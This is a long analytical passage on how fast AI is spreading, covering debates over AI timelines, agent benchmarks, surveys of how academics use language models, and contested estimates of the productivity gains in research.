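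Patel used the argument to cast doubt on current AI. If agents could already do whole jobs, he reasoned, employers would be using them in place of new staff, so slow adoption means the agents still lack something, which he suspected was the ability to learn on the job. When he asked models to pick the best clips from a transcript, they did reasonably well but did not improve with feedback as a human editor would. If he is right, the slow adoption of today's agents is poor evidence about how fast better ones will spread.

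Amodei thought the delays were real even for capable products. Large companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months later than start-ups do. Their programmers can install it just as easily, but lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to plan how to introduce it. He expected AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast", and allowed one to five years between the arrival of powerful AI and trillions of dollars in revenue. Amodei has an interest in predicting fast adoption, so his account of the delays is more credible than his forecast.

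An agent that does a whole job removes much of the work of dividing tasks between people and machines. It could also start sooner than a person. A historian with money for a research assistant might spend three months advertising the job, interviewing candidates and training the person she chooses, whereas an agent could start that afternoon. But rules written for people would remain. The archive may require assistants to sign a confidentiality agreement and have no rule for software, and someone would still have to take responsibility for mistakes.

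Kapoor himself has helped to test agents on whole jobs. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026), he, Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded but made two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. Apple did not have to reorganise anything first. But the team warned Apple that agents might flood the store with spam, which could force the company to change its procedures later. Agents may therefore postpone some reorganisation rather than make it unnecessary.

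### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think the debate about superintelligence is framed wrongly. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), they compare AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which all simplify a complicated world so that many people can coordinate. Markets do this with prices. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders also sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load, but grain elevator owners profited at the farmers' expense by mixing better wheat into worse.

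A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of text. Farrell and Shalizi expect this to be useful inside organisations, for example to translate between departments' jargon or combine information scattered across offices. But every simplification leaves something out, and people will fight over who gains and loses from what it omits.

They don't think AI can simply replace bureaucracy, because officials often have to choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. A research funder faces the same problem when choosing between a safe project on malaria and a risky one on dark matter. More intelligence can improve the funder's estimates of what each project will achieve, but no calculation can settle how to weigh malaria research against dark matter research. Because this objection applies however capable AI becomes, it is a stronger reason to expect institutions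 to keep their role than the mistakes current models make.

They also argue that models trained to do well on average will do badly on rare or new cases. This is a danger if a funder uses AI to screen unusual proposals. But AI has helped prove previously unproved theorems, so such training does not prevent useful work on new problems.

Farrell and Shalizi decline to make forecasts, but their account is compatible with AI spreading quickly. For example, a funder could start using AI within a year to summarise every proposal, and its committee could then spend decades arguing about what the summaries leave out.

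### How fast has AI spread so far?

The camps also disagree about how fast AI has spread already. Stanford's *AI Index 2026* reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population in three years. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a comparison in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20% within three. They objected that computers cost far more and that the comparison ignored how many hours people used each technology. In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander answers that AI's spread still counts as fast even if its low price is the reason.

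The main objection in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is that deployment is not the same as diffusion, which depends on how many people use AI, for how long and for what. Data on hours supported this objection in August 2024, when generative AI assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours. By spring 2026 the share was 6.3%, according to the FRED Blog, at least 1.8 times as high as about twenty months earlier.

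In the past week, 39.2% of workers had used AI for work. If they worked as long as everyone else, AI assisted with about 16% of their hours, or six and a half hours in a forty-hour week. Even at the slowest growth these figures allow, the AI-assisted share of all work hours would double about every two years and reach half in about six. Growth could slow well before then, and assisted hours are not the same as hours saved, which stood at only 2.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that adoption figures exaggerate how much people use AI, but the measure they prefer has risen quickly.

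Hours of use are also becoming a worse measure of AI adoption. For example, an agent that analyses data overnight may add almost nothing to the hours a researcher reports. *ai is not normal technology* objects that surveys miss business use and the heaviest users. Alexander adds that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since the average person uses Amazon for only a few minutes a week.

Another disputed figure is a widely shared chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than other well-known services. The guide calls it misleading. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until a person's friends join, Spotify initially required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. The chart also ends after two months, when many users were just curious, and ChatGPT apparently needed another year to reach 200 million. Growth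 later sped up, however, with weekly use among Americans tripling in about six months by Epoch AI's estimate.

Narayanan's example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models is also out of date. In an interview with O'Reilly, he said that even among paying users, fewer than 7% had been using them on a given day. A single product change, GPT-5's automatic model selection, then removed much of this delay in adoption.

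How doctors use AI is harder to measure. The guide cites a survey by the American Medical Association in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. This is far lower than Alexander's figure of 76% for "clinical decision-making", which could cover anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment. Neither figure measures how often doctors followed the advice.

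### Longer tasks and finished projects

The strongest evidence for faster change concerns what AI can do. METR measures this by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the horizon was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in nine or ten months.

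The time horizon does not measure adoption. It mostly describes software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and a researcher cannot simply hand over a week's work to a model that fails half the time. Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study is probably closer to these tasks than to writing software. Still, longer horizons make it possible to delegate whole projects, and few organisations would reorganise around agents that could work for only a few minutes.

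The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whole jobs. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test agents on freelance projects that customers had paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

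A gain of this size can remove an economic barrier to adoption. Suppose a laboratory would pay a freelancer $1,000 for an animated diagram. It could ask an agent first and hire the freelancer only if the result is not good enough. If checking costs C, the agent succeeds with probability p and the agent itself costs almost nothing, the expected cost is

C + 1,000 × (1 − p)

dollars. This is cheaper than going straight to the freelancer when C is less than 1,000p. At a success rate of 2.5%, checking has to cost less than $25. At 41.3% it can cost up to $413. The laboratory's procedures are the same in both cases, so here a better model does weaken a barrier outside itself.

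But the index does not record whether customers have switched to agents. It also covers work that is unusually easy to hand over, because a freelance customer has already separated the project from other work and written a brief. Much academic work has no such brief, and a doctoral student often finds out what the project is by doing it.

### Where the camps agree, and what would separate them

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with their rivals more than their public debates suggest. In November 2025, they and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until roughly that point, and that it would not be one if companies built and deployed strong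 AGI within the next decade.

They also agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet and that models may soon match experts on most existing tests. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. All five thought the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science on its own. The proofs of 2026 make the expectation about science look too cautious, at least for mathematics.

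They disagree mainly about when strong AGI will arrive and how companies could build it. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would require long experience in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

The pace of AI research should start to show fairly soon which of the two views is right. Both sides expected that automating part of the work would speed up progress, but not dramatically, because other parts would become bottlenecks. METR's estimate that the pace has doubled already casts doubt on that expectation. If the pace levels off near twice the old one, bottlenecks are probably still limiting progress. If it keeps rising towards ten times the old pace, *AI 2027* will look much more plausible. Outsiders may struggle to tell which is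 happening, because companies control most of the evidence. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* discusses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's proposals for companies to share data on changes to their code and on how much AI raises productivity, but notes that they may be unwilling to. It also describes a panel of 100 to 200 experts, economists and forecasters whose predictions researchers can later compare with events.

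According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan would change his mind if a general personal assistant worked without any setup in 2025 or 2026. Companies now sell general personal assistants, so whether they meet this condition depends on how reliably they work for people who make no special effort to adapt to them.

The most useful comparison in universities would be between successive generations of agents. Researchers could measure how long after each generation's release a tenth of a field's scholars are giving it whole projects every week. This lag should stay about the same as agents improve if the main barriers lie outside the model, but should shrink with each generation, even where universities have not changed their rules, if capable agents are as easy to take on as human colleagues.

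## How widely and how deeply do academics use language models now?

By 2026, more than four in five academics who answered surveys had used AI. In the surveys that asked about frequency, more than half used it every week. Far fewer regularly let an AI agent write and run their analyses, and there is little sign that academics hand over whole projects to AI.

### Ever, weekly and daily use

In June 2024 the economist Marina Chugunova and colleagues surveyed the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, two large German research organisations. They invited all staff, and 6,215 researchers completed the survey. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, reports that 22.2% of respondents never used AI for work and 25.9% used it at least daily. The institute describes the sample as broadly representative of the two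 organisations but gives no response rate. The questions covered all kinds of AI tools, although many respondents may have had chatbots in mind.

*Generative artificial intelligence usage by researchers at work* (2024) reports on earlier use, among about 1,650 researchers in 2023. About 17% used generative AI at work more than once a week, and a third had never used it. Nearly half of the sample studied or developed AI, so use among academics in general was probably lower.

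Later surveys give more recent figures but recruited respondents less systematically. The publisher Elsevier's *Researcher of the Future* (2025) had respondents in 113 countries. APPAM, an American association of policy researchers, advertised its *2026 AI Survey* (2026) on social media and by email, and non-members could also answer. In Russia, HSE University surveyed about 1,200 scientists, according to *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* in the newspaper Российская газета (2026). The reported figures for weekly and daily use appear to be shares of those who use generative AI, so the table converts them into shares of everyone surveyed. A Google team surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026).

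| Source | Date | Respondents | Use at all | Weekly or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative artificial intelligence usage by researchers at work* | 2023 | About 1,650 | 67% | 17% | 6% |
| Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition | June 2024 | 6,215 | 78% | Not reported | 26% |
| *Researcher of the Future* | Aug–Sept 2025 | 3,234 | 84% (58% for work) | Not reported | Not reported |
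| APPAM | Apr–May 2026 | 322 | Over 80% | Nearly two-thirds | Not reported |
| Российская газета | Published July 2026 | About 1,200 | 85% | About 57% | About 29% |
| Codreanu and colleagues | Published Sept 2026 | Over 600 | Not reported | Not reported | Nearly half |

These figures probably overstate use among all academics, because people who use AI have more reason to answer a survey about it. Suppose 70% of academics use AI and users are twice as likely to respond as non-users. Then about 82% of respondents will be users (0.7 × 2 / (0.7 × 2 + 0.3)).

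The share of researchers who have ever used AI is also a poor measure of recent change. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), a survey cited in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026), found that 81% of the published authors it surveyed used language models. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found the same share among 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Most of the growth since 2024 therefore seems to be in how often researchers use AI and what they use it for.

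### Estimating use from published text

Language model use can also be estimated from published papers, which avoids relying on who answers a survey. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some words that language models use often, such as "delve", became much more common in abstracts. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues compared the frequency of such words in biomedical abstracts with the frequency predicted from earlier trends. If a word would normally have appeared in 1% of abstracts but appeared in 6%, models must have been used for at least 5% of them. The true share is probably higher, because a model can edit a text without adding that word. Trišović reports that, by this method, models were used for at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

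Weixin Liang and colleagues treat a field's papers as a mixture of human and AI-assisted sentences and estimate the proportions. If a word appears in a share h of the sentences people write and a share m of those a model writes, it should appear in a share

f = (1 − α)h + αm

of all sentences, where α is the share that a model wrote or altered. Researchers can measure h in papers from before ChatGPT and m in text that they have a model produce. Suppose h is 2%, m is 12% and f turns out to be 4%. Then α is (4 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 20%. Liang and colleagues use many words at once and choose the α that fits them best.

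*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites an estimate that language model use was as high as 22% in computer science by September 2024, compared with about 9% in mathematics.

The method works for a large body of text because chance variation averages out. In the example, 10,000 sentences give an estimate of 20% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The ten sentences of a single abstract give a standard error of about 62 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. Even a sentence that contains the telltale word has a 40% chance of having been written entirely by a human.

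Using more words helps, but writers also differ in style. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which seven AI-writing detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers.

Both estimates of AI-assisted writing stop in 2024. Extending them to 2026 would be risky because authors can delete words known to signal AI use, newer models may use different ones, and people pick up vocabulary from the models they use. The estimates also miss AI help with reading or coding, which can't be detected in the text. This is one reason they are so much lower than the 78% of German researchers who used AI in 2024.

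### From editing to agents

In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji used more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics to study what scientists ask ChatGPT to do. The Chinese technology site 智东西 reported in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) that reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication 27%.

OpenAI's summary of the study, *Science at the Frontier*, reports that 68% of these scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. But a scientist had to send only three such messages during the study to be counted. In 36% of the messages about ideas, scientists asked for improvements to an idea they already had, and in 35% they asked for help with a specific problem they supplied. They asked ChatGPT to propose a research question in only 23%.

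All the participants had joined a programme that gave them free access. Software sorted their messages and nobody read them. This protected their privacy, but the reporter 许 (2026) notes in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that it left no way to check the categories by hand.

Different groups of academics use AI differently. In Anthropic's survey of social scientists, the most common use was writing code to analyse data, followed by editing. Only a third of those who used AI had ever drafted prose with it. In Elsevier's survey, as quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Researcher of the Future* (2025), 61% used AI to find and summarise new research, 38% to analyse data and 38% to draft papers.

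Frequent use is less common than these figures suggest. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers. Nearly half frequently used AI to gather information and edit text, and fewer used it to review papers or decide where to submit them.

Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises an Anthropic analysis of 207,049 research sessions with Claude. Scientists used Claude most for tasks it already did well, not for the problems they considered hardest. Researchers may be using AI where it works, in which case the mix of tasks should change as models improve.

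The share of academics who use coding agents is the best available measure of deeper use. These agents can write, run and revise an analysis without a person approving each step. In an Anthropic survey of social scientists, 20% said they used coding agents more than once a week. But Anthropic had recruited them for a study that offered free access to Claude, so they were probably keener on AI than the average social scientist.

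A count based on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, gives a much lower figure. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* (Yang, 2026) estimated that 2.1% of scientists whose GitHub profiles link to a researcher ID used Claude Code in February 2026. This count covers only one agent and probably misses researchers who keep their code private, so the true share of academics who used agents in early 2026 was probably between the two figures.

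Neither figure shows that agents run whole projects. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), a study in which researchers thought aloud as they worked, none of them relied on AI from start to finish. They used it mainly to explore unfamiliar literature and to write or rewrite text.

### Field, career stage, language and country

Fields differ most in their use of agents. In Anthropic's survey, 39% of economists used one every week, compared with 25% of political scientists, 6% of public health researchers and 4% of education researchers. Economists often work with data and code already on their computers, so an agent can take over more of their work.

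Mathematics had one of the lowest rates of AI-assisted writing in 2024, yet Jedlička counts theorem proving among AI's main scientific successes. So a field can gain important results from AI while most of its researchers write their papers without it.

Younger researchers generally use AI more. In Springer Nature's survey, about 48% of those with less than three years' experience often used it to gather information and edit papers, compared with 34% of those with at least twenty years' experience. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs in Anthropic's survey used coding agents weekly, more than twice the share of tenured professors. Yang found a different pattern on GitHub, where mid-career researchers used Claude Code less than both younger and older ones. He suggests that academics who don't yet have tenure avoid risks.

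Women use AI less than men, and Chugunova and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in familiarity with AI. Women who had started using AI found it as helpful as men did. But familiarity with chatbots may not close the gap in the use of agents. In Anthropic's survey, researchers with typically male names were twice as likely to use coding agents as those with typically female names, and the gap was slightly larger among those who had already tried AI.

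Trišović notes that use is especially high among scholars whose first language is not English, who have more to gain from help with editing. Elsevier found that 69% of researchers in China had used AI for work, compared with 58% worldwide. The gap is wider in peer review. A survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, described in NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), found that 77% of those in China had used AI for reviewing, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. Language is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since many researchers in Europe also do not write in their first language.

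### What slows deeper use

Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for more expertise. In a survey of 251 of these scientists, about 45% said that having to check or correct answers limited the tool's value. Agents may make checking harder because they produce more work between checks.

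Confidentiality prevents academics from using language models on patient records and other sensitive data. Reviewers must also keep unpublished manuscripts private, so many journals restrict or ban AI in peer review, yet more than half of the researchers in the Frontiers survey had used it for reviewing. German researchers mentioned legal uncertainty most often as a barrier (17.6%), just ahead of lack of knowledge (17.4%) and lack of suitable tools (16.6%).

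Most publishers refused to accept language models as authors soon after a paper appeared with ChatGPT as its lead author, according to *Scientists Increasingly Using AI to Help Write Papers*. *Science* and *Nature* allow authors to use the models if they acknowledge the help. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* that every major publisher has issued disclosure requirements since 2023, but that policies still differ between journals and between funders.

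Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment*, a survey of 4,003 American researchers in late 2025, found deep divisions over AI but broad support for disclosing its use. But in a 2025 survey reported in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026), 39% said they always disclosed their use and a third said they never had.

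Researchers at Peking University found a declaration of AI use in 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, or 0.1%, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). The share had risen to 0.43% by early 2025. Some researchers may have declared their use on the journal's submission form but not in the paper, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap between declared and actual use.

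Authors have reason to keep quiet about using AI. Castellacci and colleagues cite evidence that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI helped with it. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of about 2,600 researchers surveyed by Oxford University Press saw a general lack of clarity about disclosure. An author who fears breaking an unclear rule may use AI only for small edits, or use it freely and hide it. Secrecy also slows the spread of AI, because colleagues cannot copy a method they never hear about.

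Some research groups have good reasons to limit AI even when the rules allow it. Ntampaka and colleagues argue that no single policy suits every group. A group competing to make discoveries first may want AI to do as much as possible, while a group that trains students may want them to write and debug their own code. If an agent does this work for a student, the project may finish sooner, but the student may learn less.

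Using AI well also takes skill. Chugunova and colleagues showed researchers a picture of a visual phenomenon and asked them to write a request that would get a language model to identify it. The team ran each request up to ten times and counted it as successful if the model gave the right answer at least once or suggested uploading the picture. Only 21% of researchers wrote a successful request, but those with training did much better. The test dates from 2024, and newer models may work better with poor instructions.

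Price matters more for heavy use than for a first try. Only 11% of the researchers in Springer Nature's survey had institutional funding for their main AI tool, and most used free versions or paid for it themselves. 智东西 reports that OpenAI plans to give more than 200,000 researchers free access, which would remove this barrier for some. But a university may still not let researchers with free individual access use the tool with confidential data.

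### A new model every year or two

Researchers who adopt a model may soon have to replace it. Trišović examined 108,514 papers that cited any of 62 language models between 2019 and 2025. She counted a model as adopted only when researchers used it to produce a result, for example to classify documents, and not when it helped them write. Researchers had adopted a model in 22,504 of the papers.

Trišović measured how long each model took to reach its highest yearly use and how long its use stayed above half that peak, which she calls its lifespan. Models released in 2019 peaked after about 4 years, those from 2022 after 2, and those from 2023 after 1.5. With each later release year, the time to peak was 27% shorter and the lifespan 23% shorter. Release year predicted both much better than a model's size or design did.

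The data exaggerate this trend if use of recent models has not yet peaked. A model released in 2023 could not show a peak four years later in data that end in 2025, and Trišović left out models whose use was still rising. The trend weakened only modestly when she restricted the analysis to models with longer records, so it is probably real, though perhaps less steep. Her software also missed about 42% of the sentences that described real adoption. These errors affect the measured height of a peak more than its timing, unless they changed over time.

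When models are replaced quickly, researchers spend a larger share of each model's useful life learning to use it properly. If a research group needs two months to test a model on its own data before relying on it, testing takes up about 4% of a four-year useful life but 11% of an eighteen-month one. Well-funded laboratories can repeat this work more easily than a historian working alone. Some skills carry over from one model to the next, and a better model may need less instruction, but the group still has to measure the new model's errors.

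Replacing models also makes studies harder to reproduce. If a company withdraws a model, nobody can rerun a study that used it to classify 50,000 speeches. Even an updated version may classify some of the speeches differently, and researchers who switch versions halfway through a project may mistake the effect of the switch for a political change. They can avoid these problems by using open-weight models, which they can download and keep. With closed models, they can at least record the exact version and save all its answers, which lets others check the analysis but not repeat the classification.

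### Faster than email, but not at every stage

Language models have spread among individual academics much faster than email did. Email took off in universities around 1994 or 1995, more than a decade after BITNET opened its first link. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by spring 2026 more than half of academics in the surveys that measured weekly use were using AI every week. Academics already had computers and internet connections, which helped AI spread.

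If weekly use of AI rose from 17% in 2023 to between 57% and 65% in 2026, as the surveys suggest, the logistic formula implies that the main phase of adoption, from 10% to 90%, takes six or seven years. This assumes that all academics will eventually use AI weekly. BITNET's main phase took about four to six years by the same formula, but its figures count universities, while the AI figures count individual academics. The AI surveys also sampled different groups of people, so the AI estimate could easily be wrong by several years.

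For research methods, citations offer the closest comparison. Successful statistical techniques usually took four to six years to collect 25 citations in medical journals, whereas language models released in 2022 and 2023 passed their peak use within about two years. The measures differ, and many more researchers publish today, but researchers do seem to take up individual models unusually fast. The spread of language models cannot yet be compared with the slower spread of machine learning as a whole, because Trišović did not measure what share of all papers used a language model in their methods.

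Coding agents are at an earlier stage. Yang's figure for Claude Code is 2.1%, which would rise to about 10% by the end of 2026 if its growth continued. That would be faster than BITNET's early growth, but it is a projection from a few months of data.

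## Do academics who use AI produce more or better research?

Academics who use language models publish more papers than similar colleagues who don't, but nobody knows how much of the difference is due to AI. The main estimates of extra output run from about 7% to 72%. The higher estimates probably overstate the effect, because economists and data scientists usually identify AI users from the same papers they count. There is much less evidence that AI makes research better. A few experiments show time savings, but only on single tasks.

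### Preprints before and after the first sign of AI

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

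The team built a detector to identify AI users. It used word frequencies to estimate how much of each abstract a model had written, much as Liang and colleagues did for whole fields. The team counted an author as an AI user from the month of their first abstract above a set threshold, then compared the change in these authors' monthly output with the change among similar authors who had no such abstracts.

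Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, ranging from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. Researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 23.7% and 46.2%. This pattern makes sense if AI mainly helps with writing in English. Names are only a rough guide to someone's first language, so the true difference between native and non-native speakers may be larger.

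Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these gains. Their data also end before reasoning models and coding agents appeared, so the results may not apply to current tools.

### How a useless detector can find a gain

BITNET's records show when each university connected, regardless of what its researchers published. No such records exist for language models, so most studies infer their use from the text of papers. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this method can produce an apparent gain even if AI has no effect.

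Suppose researchers submit an average of half a paper a month, at random times, and AI makes no difference to their output. A detector flags one paper in five at random. All the papers a researcher submitted in the months before their first flag must be unflagged, so those months contain an average of 0.4 papers each. Later months can contain both flagged and unflagged papers, so their average is 0.5. If the first flag is treated as the date of adoption, researchers appear to become 25% more productive after adopting AI.

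A comparison group does not solve the problem. Researchers whom the detector never flags average 0.4 papers in every month, so their output looks flat. If the detector flags a share p of papers, the false gain is

1 / (1 − p) − 1

which is 11% when p is 0.1 and 43% when p is 0.3.

Renault and colleagues also tested this on real preprints. With a detector like the original one, they found an average gain of about 43%. They then replaced the detector with rules unrelated to AI. Flagging at random produced a gain of about 35%, and flagging the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find" produced one of about 45%. When they applied the AI detector to papers from before ChatGPT existed, they still found a gain of about 12%.

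Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the problem was real but too small to explain their whole result. Their detector flagged 14.7% of papers, which by the formula would create a false gain of 17%. Words like "data" create a larger false gain because they appear in far more papers. They then estimated the link between AI use and output using methods that avoid or account for the problem.

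| Method | Extra output among AI users |
|---|---|
| Gain above that from random flags at the same rate | 13–20% |
| Output in early 2024 compared with early 2022, for authors flagged in 2023 | 17–25% |
| Comparison group that includes authors who adopted AI later | 7% |

The 7% figure is probably too low if AI does raise output, because some of the comparison group started using AI during the study. The 17–25% figure has no comparison group, so it would include any general rise in the number of preprints. But when the team applied the same method to years before ChatGPT, it found no gain. AI use therefore seems to be linked to higher output, though the gain is probably well below the original estimates.

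None of these methods accounts for the possibility that early adopters already differed from other academics. A postdoc who wins a large grant may try new tools and write more papers in the same year, but would have written more papers even without the tools. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the new estimates are causal either.

### Journal articles in the social sciences

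Anyone can post a preprint, so an increase in preprints might consist of work that journals would reject. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) therefore counts peer-reviewed articles by economists, psychologists and other social scientists. Its latest version, from October 2026, covers articles published from 2019 to 2025.

The team selected 12 words and word stems whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. They classed an author as an AI user if these words made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts after 2022 than before. They matched each of 53,709 users with a non-user who was similar in publication record, field, career stage and other characteristics.

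AI users published about 19% more than their matches in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The average researcher in the sample had published 0.64 articles in 2022, so the 2025 gain is about half an article a year. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch had earlier estimated gains of 15% for 2023 and 36% for 2024 in the magazine ProMarket.

The groups that gained most were similar to those for preprints. In 2025 the gain was 97% in countries whose languages are least like English and 57% in English-speaking ones. It was also larger for early-career researchers (82%) than for senior ones (64%), but about the same for women and men.

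A 72% gain is hard to explain by faster writing alone. To publish 72% more in the same number of hours, a researcher has to spend 42% less time on each article. If writing takes a quarter of that time, output would rise by only a third even if AI made writing instantaneous. AI users may also have saved time on coding and analysis, or used AI to finish old drafts. If they finished old drafts, part of the gain would be temporary, because it would end once the backlog was cleared.

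The way the study identifies AI users could also exaggerate the gain. Suppose again that AI has no effect, and that each abstract published after 2022 has a 20% chance of containing one of the telltale words, which nobody used before. Half of the researchers publish one article in the next three years and half publish four. The method labels 20% of the first group as AI users and 59% of the second, because a telltale word has more chances to appear in four abstracts than in one. The supposed users average 3.2 articles and the non-users 2.0, an apparent gain of 61%. Matching researchers on their output before 2022 does not prevent this error.

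The real error may be much smaller than in this example. Filimonovic and colleagues tried other ways of identifying users and choosing matches, and their estimates for 2025 stayed between about 52% and 88%. But all these methods rely on the wording of papers published after 2022.

Undetected AI use biases the estimate in the opposite direction. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, AI had helped write almost 90% of papers in PubMed Central, a large free archive. If social scientists use AI nearly as much, most of the "non-users" in 2025 were users too, and the comparison would miss any gain the two groups shared.

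Paper counts can also rise because researchers split their work into smaller pieces. Suppose a study takes 20 weeks of research and each paper takes four weeks to write. Publishing the study as two papers instead of one adds four weeks. If AI cuts the writing to one week per paper, splitting the study adds only one week, and the researcher gets twice as many papers from the same findings. Splitting is unlikely to explain the whole increase in social science, because AI users also published about 81% more articles in the top 5% of journals, which are less likely to accept a fragment of a study.

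### Is the work any better?

Journal rankings suggest little change in average quality. Filimonovic and colleagues found that AI users' articles appeared in journals that ranked about 1% higher on average in 2025. When they identified users only from single-authored papers, where it is clearer who wrote the text, the improvement was not statistically significant.

The spread around the average widened. Each year's best-placed article appeared in a journal that ranked about 5% higher, and the worst-placed in one that ranked about 3% lower. Some of this is chance, since someone who publishes more articles is likely to have both a higher-placed best article and a lower-placed worst one. After an adjustment for the number of articles, the best-placed article's journal still ranked about 3% higher, but the decline for the worst-placed was no longer statistically significant.

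Researchers can use the time AI saves on a paper to improve it or to start the next one. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, used a mathematical model to show why they may choose the next paper. If a paper takes ten weeks, an author who spends one more week improving it gives up the time needed for a tenth of another paper. If AI cuts the total to five weeks, the same week is enough for a fifth of another paper, so the author has more reason to stop making improvements early.

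AI has also made good writing a worse guide to good research. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each preprint's abstract from the length of its sentences and words. Among preprints with no sign of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted preprints they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

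Before language models, an author who could explain a difficult result in fluent, technical prose had usually spent a long time working on it. A model can now produce such prose about a weak result in seconds. Editors who used the writing as a quick first test can no longer rely on it, just as submissions are rising, which adds to the strain on peer review. But the reversal does not mean that AI made any particular paper worse, because the most complex AI-assisted abstracts may come from authors who had little to say and so let the model do most of the writing.

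Other evidence suggests that AI-assisted papers are not generally weaker. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 papers in health informatics and found that AI-assisted ones were more focused and cited related work more fully. These are features of presentation, and a well-presented paper can still be wrong. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined a decade of trends in the language and content of papers and in how researchers collaborate, and found that many continued unchanged after 2022.

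### AI in the analysis itself

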